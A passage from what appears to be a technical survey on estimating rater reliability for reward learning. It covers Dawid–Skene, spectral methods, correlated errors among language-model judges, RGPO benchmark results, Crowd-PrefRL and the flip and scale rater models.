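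When raters choose between two answers, Allman and colleagues prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 raters are enough to identify the error rates for almost all parameter values, where r is the number of latent labels and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is three raters for two latent labels and five for three. A developer would have three latent labels after adding "equally good" as a label while still making raters pick one output. Allman and colleagues cite an example with three latent labels and four raters in which infinitely many sets of error rates fit the same votes, even though the votes supply 15 numbers for 14 unknowns. Their results also assume that the developer knows how many latent labels there are.

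These theorems assume exact vote probabilities, which would take unlimited data to measure, and they don't ensure that EM finds the right solution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues address both problems with a better starting point for EM. Their spectral method splits the raters into three groups, averages the answers within each group, and treats the groups as three raters. It then builds a three-way table of how the groups' answers vary together. Under the model, this table is a sum of simple components, one per latent label, which can be separated by a calculation similar to finding eigenvectors. The components give each group's average confusion matrix. Comparing a rater's answers with those of another group then gives that rater's own matrix, which EM refines.

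Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough raters and comparisons, a single round of EM from this starting point recovers every latent label with high probability. The estimated error rates are then about as precise as any method could make them. The proof assumes that raters' errors are independent and that, on average within each group of raters, the right answer is the most likely one.

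The proof can require a great many comparisons. In the one-coin version, the number grows with the inverse sixth power of the third-best rater's distance from chance. If that rater's accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.6, this factor increases 4,096-fold. The bound on the error is also loose. For 100 raters who all judge the same 1,000 comparisons, it guarantees with 95% probability that every estimated accuracy is within 0.34 of the truth, which is nearly useless as a margin of error. The more useful result is that the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

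*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) instead estimates reliability directly from triplets of raters. It also proves that the best achievable error depends on the reliability of the three most informative raters and the average reliability of all raters. This fits the hand calculation, where three informative raters make the equations solvable and the average can rule out the reversed solution.

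### When raters share mistakes

Suppose raters 2 and 3 both tend to favour confident-sounding answers. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they now err together on 12% of comparisons instead of the 6% expected from independent errors. Their agreement rate rises from 0.62 to 0.74, so the developer measures s₂s₃ as 0.48 instead of 0.24. The other two agreement rates stay the same, and the equations give:

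| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Rater 2 now looks like the best of the three, and rater 1 looks no better than rater 3. When raters 2 and 3 both disagree with rater 1, the fitted model gives their answer a 92% chance of being right, but rater 1 is right in 64% of these cases. Deliberate copying would distort the estimates in the same way.

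The developer couldn't detect the problem from the fit, because the one-coin model reproduces all three agreement rates exactly. A fourth rater makes it detectable. If rater 4 has accuracy 0.75 and errs independently, the triplets 1-2-4 and 1-3-4 both give an estimate of 0.90 for rater 1's accuracy, while 1-2-3 still gives 0.78. If all the raters erred independently, these estimates would differ only by sampling error. But if rater 4 shared the others' habit, the triplets could all give the same wrong estimate.

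The starting estimate in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' one-coin algorithm is especially vulnerable to this problem because each rater's estimate is calculated using the two other raters whose answers are most strongly associated. Here, rater 1's estimate uses raters 2 and 3, whose agreement is inflated.

The best recent measurements of shared mistakes come from language models that judge text in place of people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured the correlation φ between each pair of models' errors and converted the average into a number of effective votes:

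n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong together on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of similar accuracy.

Kohli estimates that ten human votes on the same kinds of tasks are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people seem less correlated than these models. The estimate may overstate how independent people are, because Kohli draws votes at random from the pooled human answers, which captures the effect of confusing items but not habits that particular raters share.

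Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which every judge beats chance, yet a rule that assumes independence errs on a fixed share of items however many judges vote. Most judges sometimes give the same wrong answer on items with one of the two labels, and the rule treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A rule that models this pattern can correct for it, because a large majority in either direction is typical only of that label. This correction wouldn't work for comparisons in random order, because the names A and B are then interchangeable and the size of a majority on its own carries no information about which output is better.

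### Few votes, uneven difficulty and rare labels

Even with independent errors, small samples can make the three-rater equations unstable. If raters 2 and 3 share only 20 comparisons, their measured agreement rate has a standard error of about 0.11, so measuring 0.51 when the true rate is 0.62 would not be unusual. With the other two agreement rates unchanged, that error would raise the estimate of rater 1's accuracy from 0.90 to 1.89, which is impossible. With 1,000 shared comparisons, a one-standard-error drop in the measured rate raises the estimate only to 0.93.

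EM keeps accuracies between 0 and 1 and uses all the votes, but its estimates are still uncertain. Even if the latent labels were known, an accuracy of 0.8 estimated from 20 comparisons would have a standard error of about 0.09. One standard error in either direction changes the log-odds weight from 1.39 to 0.90 or 2.09, so one rater could get more than twice the weight of an equally accurate rater by chance.

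Raters' errors can be correlated even when the raters share no habits, because some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose three raters are each right 95% of the time on the easy half of the comparisons and 55% of the time on the hard half, for an overall accuracy of 0.75. Each pair agrees on 70.5% of comparisons, from which the equations estimate an accuracy of 0.82 for each rater. The ranking is unaffected, but the posterior labels become too confident. Under the model, a unanimous answer has a 99% chance of being right, but the true figure is 92%. Difficulty explained little of the problem in Kohli's data. Grouping the MNLI items by how much people disagreed about them accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with finer groups.

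Rare latent labels weaken the evidence when each rater has a full confusion matrix. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) derives the covariance between two classifiers in this case. Write b for f(A) − f(B), the difference between the class frequencies, and π for a rater's average accuracy over the two labels. The covariance is

(1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)

If A always means the longer output, and the longer output is better 95% of the time, then b is 0.9 and the covariance is 19% of what it would be with equal frequencies. A rater who judges 100 of these comparisons sees about five in which the shorter output is better. An accuracy of 0.8 estimated from five cases has a standard error of 0.18, even if the true labels are known. Randomizing which output is called A makes the two labels equally common, and the one-coin model pools the evidence from both. But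 neither will show that a rater usually picks the longer output when the shorter one is better.

### How much the model gains over majority voting

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the methods on five sets of human judgements with answer keys. The last three columns show the percentage of items that each method got wrong.

| Task | Items | Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, majority start | Dawid–Skene, spectral start |
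|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 39 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 10 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 4.6 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| Web search relevance | 2,665 | 5.8 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 |

Dawid–Skene made fewer errors than majority voting on every task, by about 3 to 14 percentage points. Spectral initialization has a stronger guarantee than majority-vote initialization, but it reduced the error rate by at most one point and did slightly worse on two tasks. All 39 raters judged every bird image, and the majority was still wrong on almost a quarter of them, so weighting can help even when each item has many votes.

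*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) is one of the benchmarks mentioned earlier in which Dawid–Skene did well. But Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, cites it to support the claim that models of this kind need many votes per item to estimate reliability stably.

In more recent tests, the gain from Dawid–Skene depends on the raters. In Beskorovainyi's retail-label simulation, its lead over majority voting grew from six or seven points to between 8.7 and 10.8 when raters missed valid items more often than they accepted invalid ones. Majority voting can't correct for this imbalance, which Dawid–Skene represents directly in each rater's confusion matrix. All of the simulated raters made their errors independently.

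Kohli's nine language models did not, and the advantage largely disappeared. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MNLI and three other tests. SNLI is similar to MNLI, AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and RewardBench consists of pairs of outputs in which the better one is known.

| Test | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single model | Prediction for independent errors |
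|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

RewardBench is the closest of these to reward learning, and Dawid–Skene didn't improve results on it. Weights based on the answer key didn't help either, so poor estimates of accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Kohli concludes that the shared errors limit performance and that better aggregation can't remove that limit.

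That conclusion is probably too strong. Balasubramanian and colleagues had six language models judge relevance, toxicity and the correctness of summaries. Weights calculated by assuming independence raised accuracy over an equal vote from 80% to 82% on relevance, from 69% to 72% on toxicity and from 60% to 61% on summaries. A model that also estimated how the judges' votes depend on one another reached 90%, 79% and 68%. Kohli's own correction for correlation was less consistent. It closed about a fifth of the gap to the prediction under independence on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI.

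Dawid–Skene can also do worse than equal weighting when there are few items. Ahn combined ratings from 30 random panels of five language models and measured the rank correlation between the results and human ratings. With 50 items, Dawid–Skene had a lower correlation than a plain average on all three benchmarks: 0.501 against 0.510 for summaries, 0.703 against 0.715 for dialogue, and 0.423 against 0.442 for translation. With 200 items, its correlation was slightly higher on the first two and almost equal on the third. The ratings often used scales of up to five points, which require up to 20 free error rates per judge. Comparisons require two, or one in the one-coin model, so they should need fewer items.

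Weighting raters by estimated reliability also gains nothing when they are equally accurate. Their log-odds weights are then equal and a majority vote is the best rule, so estimating separate weights can only add noise. Ahn suggests checking how unevenly judges agree before weighting them. Across 60 panels, the advantage of Ahn's own weighting method over a plain average was larger where agreement was more uneven, with rank correlations of 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on dialogue.

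Better labels don't always produce a better model. Beskorovainyi trained classifiers on the simulated votes and scored them by F1, which combines the share of valid items found with the share of accepted items that are valid. With three votes per item, a classifier that used short character sequences scored 0.973 when trained on Dawid–Skene labels and 0.956 when trained on majority labels. A simpler classifier that used whole words scored 0.952 with both. Even with perfect labels it reached only 0.966, so label errors were not the main limit on its score.

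## How are the estimates used to relabel and weight comparisons before training?

The simplest way to use Dawid–Skene in reward learning is to run it before training starts. A developer fits Dawid–Skene to the raters' votes, trains on the labels it infers instead of the majority labels, and can weight some comparisons more heavily than others. The training method barely changes. Huang and colleagues tested this approach on language models in July 2026. In 2024, Chhan and colleagues trained simulated robots on the votes of simulated raters, using a faster method related to Dawid–Skene.

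### From votes to a weighted loss

Huang and colleagues call their method Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Votes and latent labels can each be A, B or a tie, so each rater has a 3×3 confusion matrix. After fitting the matrices with EM, RGPO takes the most probable latent label for each comparison. If that label is A or B, the corresponding output becomes the chosen one, even if most raters picked the other. If the label is a tie, RGPO drops the comparison, because DPO requires a chosen output.

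RGPO then decides how much each remaining comparison should count. It gives rater j a reliability score qⱼ, the average of the three diagonal entries of the rater's confusion matrix. Each diagonal entry is the probability of a correct answer for one latent label. For each comparison, RGPO sets tie votes aside and calculates the share of reliability behind each output:

P(A) = (sum of qⱼ over raters who chose A) / (sum of qⱼ over raters who chose A or B)

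P(B) is the remainder. The entropy H = −P(A) log₂ P(A) − P(B) log₂ P(B) measures how evenly the support is split, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even one. The comparison's weight is

w = ½(1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ))

Here the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0, and λ is a scaling coefficient that Huang and colleagues normally set to 1. RGPO multiplies the comparison's DPO loss by w.

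If five equally reliable raters split 3 to 2, P(A) is 0.6, H is 0.971 and w is 0.51. For a unanimous vote, H is 0 and w is 0.88, so the 3-to-2 vote counts 58% as much. Even a perfectly split vote has a weight of 0.50, so no comparison counts much less than the 3-to-2 one. Because tie votes don't count, two votes for A and two ties give the same weight as four votes for A, provided the inferred label is A.

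This only partly answers Huang and colleagues' own objection that DPO treats a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote. Multiplying a loss by 0.51 makes each training step smaller, but the loss still falls as the gap between the two outputs widens. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead puts the weight inside the probability of the observed choice, so a comparison with weight ½ has no effect on training.

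### The raters behind the two datasets

Huang and colleagues used the helpfulness judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 227 raters supplied four answers per comparison, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field, so a 3-to-2 vote can't occur. About a quarter of the overall judgements in MultiPref are ties. Jha found that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of comparisons.

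RGPO estimates six free error rates for each MultiPref rater, from an average of about 184 answers per rater. Most reliability scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.646. A rater who answers at random would score 1/3. Some raters scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to those raters having judged very few comparisons.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which about 1,000 raters in the United States graded outputs on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three raters graded each output, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Filtering removed about half of the ratings before the original release. Huang and colleagues used the individual scores from Zhang and colleagues, which also cover outputs excluded from the original release for high disagreement.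 For each of the 11,824 comparisons, they turned each rater's two scores into a vote for the higher-scored output or a tie.

### How the trained models scored

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two small chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, combining it with DPO and two DPO variants, SimPO and IPO. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token (a small unit of text) and doesn't keep the trained model close to a starting model. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected outputs rather than an ever wider one.

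They measured the results on two benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. One of them, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

This judge favors long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised the baseline model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be verbose instead of concise. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to predict the win rate if both answers were equally long. After this correction, the same change of prompt raised the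 win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Huang and colleagues used the 500 difficult prompts in Arena-Hard to compare their models' answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) gives Arena-Hard's agreement with Chatbot Arena as 90.8%.

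The table shows win rates in percent. Arrows run from the ordinary method, which treats all raters equally, to the same method with RGPO.

| Dataset | Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama | Starting model | 31.6 | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| None | Qwen | Starting model | 43.3 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref | Llama | DPO | 39.5 → 40.7 | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 |
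| MultiPref | Llama | SimPO | 52.6 → 53.3 | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 |
| MultiPref | Llama | IPO | 43.1 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 |
| MultiPref | Qwen | DPO | 49.7 → 51.2 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref | Qwen | SimPO | 69.1 → 85.4 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref | Qwen | IPO | 57.9 → 59.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | DPO | 29.0 → 29.4 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 |
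| HelpSteer2 | Llama | SimPO | 12.3 → 25.6 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | IPO | 31.3 → 32.6 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | DPO | 40.3 → 39.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | SimPO | 23.3 → 31.4 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | IPO | 40.6 → 40.0 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores. The four that fell were all Qwen's, and none fell by more than 1.1 points. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the gains as statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The average gain was 8.3 points with SimPO and 1.1 points with DPO and IPO.

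On HelpSteer2, RGPO's large gains over ordinary SimPO come mostly from reducing the damage that SimPO does to the model. Ordinary SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9 to 6.1, while SimPO with RGPO cut it to 26.1. Across all the methods, 11 of the 18 RGPO scores on HelpSteer2 are lower than those of the model before any of this training.

The smaller gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Huang and colleagues list a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so their results don't show how much a second run would differ. Their test of the scaling coefficient λ gives some idea. As λ rose from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5, the length-controlled scores for Llama with DPO were 36.1, 38.3, 37.7, 36.9, 36.4 and 39.1. There is no obvious reason for a real effect to rise, fall and rise again, and the range is about as large as the gain credited to RGPO.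 *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also shows a weakness in the measure, since a Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate could vary from 23% to 29% with the length it was told to aim for.

A language-model judge may also agree with some raters more than others. Jha tested three such judges on MultiPref and found that each agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. GPT-4 Turbo was not one of the three, but if it has the same tendency, a method that gives crowdworkers more influence would score better for that reason alone.

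### Where the gain comes from

Huang and colleagues also tested the parts of RGPO separately, using Llama, MultiPref and DPO.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Consistency weights without Dawid–Skene | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Dawid–Skene labels without weights | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |
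| Ordinary DPO without low-confidence answers | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |

Relabelling alone produced about 70% of the length-controlled gain and 60% of the Arena-Hard gain. Weighting without relabelling did little or made the scores slightly worse. Stronger weighting doesn't seem to help either. When Huang and colleagues used 1 − H directly as the weight, which would give a 3-to-2 vote a weight of only 0.03, the length-controlled score fell to 35.5, the same as for ordinary DPO. They suggest that such low weights make training too weak. The best length-controlled score came with λ = 3, where the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66, so all comparisons count almost equally.

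If relabelling accounts for most of the effect, much of that effect may come from the comparisons it removes. Compared with treating raters equally, Dawid–Skene raises the share of comparisons labelled as ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that their method identifies ambiguous comparisons that equal treatment forces into a binary choice.

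In the paper's own examples, however, RGPO sometimes chooses a winner when raters are evenly split. For a MultiPref prompt asking for ways to keep food warm, two raters preferred one answer and two preferred the other. RGPO kept the comparison and chose a winner. For reliability scores in the usual range of 0.5 to 0.8, the comparison's weight would be at most 0.52, which is still almost 60% of the weight of a unanimous vote. On HelpSteer2, RGPO also chose a winner for a story about two warring duchies after two votes for each output and one tie.

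Removing more ties leaves 7,424 MultiPref comparisons for training instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. Each pass through the data (epoch) also takes 19% less time for Llama with DPO. Huang and colleagues credit the faster training partly to their weighting, but the smaller dataset seems to account for all of it.

To show that Dawid–Skene picks the right comparisons to drop, they would need to compare it with dropping the same number at random. Their nearest test removes only the 4% of answers that raters marked as unsure or guesses. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with random selection, but on a different task, training models to detect sexist posts. With GPT-4o, using half of the training pairs, selected mainly by rater agreement, gave an F1 score of 0.819, and using a random half gave 0.814, which is well within the margin of error. Training only on posts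 that had split six raters evenly lowered the score from 0.724 to 0.653. Training only on evenly split examples can therefore hurt performance, but removing them may not matter much when they are a small part of a larger dataset.

### What the reliability scores leave out

RGPO infers labels from the full confusion matrices, so its labels effectively use log-odds weights. Its consistency weights instead add up the raw scores qⱼ, and the difference can be large. In the earlier 3-to-2 vote, three raters with accuracy 0.6 chose A and two with accuracy 0.9 chose B. If those accuracies are used as the scores, the totals are 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for A and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for B. RGPO would treat this as an even split and give it the lowest possible weight, even though B is 24 times as likely as A to be better.

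The raw scores also credit raters who contribute nothing. Someone who answers at random has a score of 1/3 and still counts 42% as much as someone with a score of 0.8. Averaging the diagonal hides differences between kinds of error as well. Consider a cautious rater and a bold one:

| Rater | Correct when A or B is better | Picks the worse output | Correct on true ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
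| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Bold | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

When the cautious rater picks A, the odds that A is better than B rise by a factor of 0.60/0.05 = 12. The bold rater's vote raises them by a factor of only 3.75. RGPO counts both votes equally when it calculates the weight.

The posterior label already contains this information, so a developer could use it directly. If q is the posterior probability that B is better, setting ties aside, the loss

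−q ln σ(r(B) − r(A)) − (1 − q) ln σ(r(A) − r(B))

is smallest when the score gap equals ln(q/(1 − q)). For the vote above, that is ln 24, or 3.18. A strong but uncertain label would then push the scores apart by a limited amount, and a label with q = ½ would pull them together.

HelpSteer2 raises a more basic problem, because even the version with individual scores has no rater identifiers. Huang and colleagues use each answer's position in the list instead, so every first answer belongs to "rater 0", every second to "rater 1", and so on up to "rater 5". With about 1,000 raters, each position probably mixes the answers of many people. Each position's confusion matrix describes an average of those people and can't separate careful raters from careless ones.

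Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the positions don't identify individual raters, but argue that they capture systematic differences. The estimated scores range from 0.479 to 0.699. Positions 0, 1 and 2 have higher and less variable ratings, and positions 3 and 4 have larger gaps between the two outputs. Wang and colleagues' recruitment method offers a simpler explanation for this pattern, because they added a fourth and fifth rater only when the first three disagreed strongly. If the list follows the order of collection, positions 3 and 4 contain judgements of unusually contentious outputs, and the differences between positions are weak evidence about the raters themselves.

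The gains on HelpSteer2 don't settle the matter either, because they could come from dropping a third of the comparisons as ties. A useful test would be to shuffle the answers within each comparison and refit the model. If the gain remained, the positions would have contributed nothing to it.

Huang and colleagues also state that their scores allow for difficulty, so that a rater who judged many ambiguous comparisons won't look worse than one who judged easy ones. This is true when "ambiguous" means that the latent label is a tie, because the score averages the rows of the confusion matrix equally and so doesn't penalise a rater for seeing many ties.

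Dawid–Skene has no term for difficulty, which matters when one output is better but the difference is hard to see. Suppose two equally skilled raters are right on 95% of easy comparisons and 55% of hard ones. One judges four easy comparisons for every hard one and is right 87% of the time. The other has the opposite mix and is right 63% of the time. Dawid–Skene attributes this gap to the raters. Estimating the latent labels jointly with reliability narrows the gap slightly but doesn't remove it, because disagreeing with an uncertain label lowers a rater's estimated reliability less than disagreeing with a certain one. In MultiPref, where experts judge prompts in their own fields, specialists in a field whose answers are hard to check could look unreliable for this reason.

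A developer can learn the reliabilities during training instead of using the separate weighting formula. *RE-PO* (2025) does this on MultiPref and raises the length-controlled score of Llama-3-8B from 36.7 to 41.1.

### A faster estimate for simulated robots

Chhan and colleagues' method, Crowd-PrefRL, relabels comparisons but gives every resulting label the same weight. Raters compare two short clips of a simulated robot's movement. A reward model learns from the inferred labels, the robot trains on the model's scores, and the raters then compare clips of the new behaviour. Errors in early labels can therefore affect which behaviours the raters see later.

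Crowd-PrefRL infers the labels with the Spectral Meta-Learner from *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, which requires no rounds of EM and has no settings to tune. It uses the same covariances as before. When errors are independent, each covariance is proportional to the product of the two raters' values of 2p − 1. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix is, roughly, the list of numbers whose pairwise products best reproduce these covariances, so its entries are proportional to each rater's 2p − 1 once the developer rules out the reversed solution. The method multiplies each vote, +1 for A or −1 for B, by the rater's entry and picks A if the sum is positive.

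These weights approximate the log-odds weights. If s = 2p − 1, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2(s + s³/3 + s⁵/5 + …)

When a rater's accuracy is near chance, the first term dominates and the weight is almost proportional to s. At an accuracy of 0.6, 2s is 0.4 and the exact log-odds weight is 0.405. At 0.9, 2s is 1.6 but the exact weight is 2.197, so the approximation gives the best raters too little influence. It still correctly favours B in the 3-to-2 vote, by 2 × 0.8 to 3 × 0.2. But if three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.65, their approximate weights are proportional to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, so the two weaker raters can outvote the best one. The optimal rule would let the best rater decide. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* acknowledges that the method may be suboptimal when one classifier is much better than the rest.

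Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 random crowds of 7 raters, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. Each rater tended to prefer the clip with the higher true reward, but raters differed in how consistently they did so, how much they favoured the end of a clip over the beginning, and how often they pressed the wrong button. Most raters' error rates fell between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study measured in people.

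The Spectral Meta-Learner made fewer labelling errors than majority voting in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. It also beat the best individual rater in nearly all of them. Its advantage over majority voting was larger when error rates varied more within a crowd, as the theory predicts.

Chhan and colleagues then trained robots on three movement tasks with two crowds of 15. In one crowd, the Spectral Meta-Learner was about four points more accurate than majority voting, and the robots trained on its labels earned higher rewards on all three tasks. On two tasks, they came close to robots trained with perfect labels. In the other crowd, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the difference in reward was small. Chhan and colleagues suggest that small improvements in the labels build up over successive rounds of feedback. This is plausible, but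 they chose the first crowd because the Spectral Meta-Learner did well on it, and each average leaves out the best two and worst two of ten runs.

The method would be harder to apply to real raters. In these experiments, every rater judged every pair of clips. But in MultiPref, each comparison has only four answers, and two raters share 2.4 comparisons on average, far too few to measure a covariance. Chhan and colleagues list sparse feedback and tests on people as future work.

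### Finding a minority with other goals

Chhan and colleagues assume only that more than half of the crowd shares a goal. To test whether the weights would reveal a minority with a different goal, they simulated a one-legged hopping robot and 15 raters. Eleven raters wanted the robot to move forward quickly, and four wanted it to jump high. The crowd compared 100 pairs of movements from an early stage of training, when fast movements tended to be slightly lower. The weights separated the two groups at about zero, with the minority's weights below the majority's. Because a negative weight reverses a rater's votes, applying these weights would have counted the minority's votes in favor of the movements it had rejected.

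Later in training, the robot had learned to move fast and jump high at the same time. Movements that were better by one standard were usually better by the other, so the two groups voted alike and the weights no longer separated them. The weights can therefore reveal different goals only if those goals conflict in the movements being compared.

With 150 raters, split into a majority of 110 and a minority of 40, Chhan and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to estimate how many groups the weights contained. It found two groups at the early stage and one at the later stage. They then inferred labels separately for each of the two early groups. The labels matched the majority's true preferences perfectly and the minority's about 99% of the time. A developer could use such labels to train a separate reward model for each group.

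The Spectral Meta-Learner can treat the smaller of two groups of raters as the majority. If the groups' goals are unrelated, the leading eigenvector corresponds to the group with the larger sum of (2p − 1)², where p is each member's accuracy in pursuing that group's own goal. Eleven raters with accuracy 0.7 have a sum of 11 × 0.4² = 1.76, and four raters with accuracy 0.95 have a sum of 4 × 0.9² = 3.24, so the four would receive all the weight.

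## How can reliability be learned together with the reward?

A developer can also estimate reliability during training, by adding a parameter for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model and fitting these parameters and the scores together to the same votes. The main practical advantage is that raters don't have to judge the same comparisons. Suppose one rater prefers A to B and B to C. Scores that fit those votes also predict that A beats C, so they provide some evidence about a second rater who only compares A with C. A reward model tends to give similar outputs similar scores, so one rater's votes can provide evidence about another even when they judged no outputs in common. This could help with data like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons have only one vote.

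The two common ways to add the parameter make similar predictions for hard comparisons but predict different error rates for a poor rater on easy ones.

### The flip model and the scale model

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built an algorithm called Crowd-BT on the flip model. Write Δ for the score gap r(A) − r(B). Then

P(rater j prefers A to B) = qⱼ σ(Δ) + (1 − qⱼ) σ(−Δ)

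The rater forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, reports it with probability q, and reports the opposite with probability 1 − q. If q is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If q is ½, both answers are equally likely whatever the scores are, so the rater's votes have no effect on the fit. If q is 0, the rater always reports the opposite preference, so reversing every vote recovers the real one.

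The flip model differs slightly from Dawid–Skene, where all votes on a comparison share one latent label and two perfect raters always agree. In the flip model, each vote has its own draw from the Bradley–Terry model, so two perfect raters can disagree when the outputs have similar scores.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, use the scale model, which multiplies the score gap by a coefficient for each rater:

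P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(αⱼΔ)

They derive it by assuming that a rater perceives each output's score with some random error and picks the output that seems better. The typical size of the error is proportional to 1/α. A rater with a large α nearly always picks the higher-scored output, one with α = 0 guesses, and one with a negative α tends to pick the lower-scored output.

The table shows how often two imperfect raters pick the higher-scored output.

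| Score gap | Flip model, q = 0.8 | Scale model, α = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Up to a gap of 2, the two raters are almost impossible to tell apart. On easier comparisons, the flip-model rater still errs 20% of the time, while the scale-model rater's errors almost disappear. The flip model therefore suits mistakes that have little to do with the outputs, such as pressing the wrong button, answering without reading or misunderstanding which end of the scale means "better". The scale model suits mistakes that come from difficulty judging the outputs. For example, a rater who can't follow a proof may miss a subtle flaw in it but will still prefer it to gibberish.

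The choice between the flip and scale models matters when a developer screens raters with easy questions. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of comparisons with a reward gap of 6. The flip model then gives q ≈ 0.95 and predicts 84% accuracy on comparisons with a gap of 2. The scale model gives α ≈ 0.49 and predicts 73%. A perfect rater (q or α of 1) would be right on 88%. If the scale model is correct, a high score on easy questions is therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy on hard ones.

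The scores also respond differently to a surprising vote under the two models. Suppose A currently leads B by 6 and a rater picks B. The slope of the loss, which measures how strongly that vote pulls the gap down, is 0.465 for the scale-model rater in the table and 0.007 for the flip-model rater, about 63 times smaller. Under the flip model, the vote is probably a slip, so a few careless answers do little damage to a well-established score. But if the score is wrong, the votes that could correct it also have little effect.

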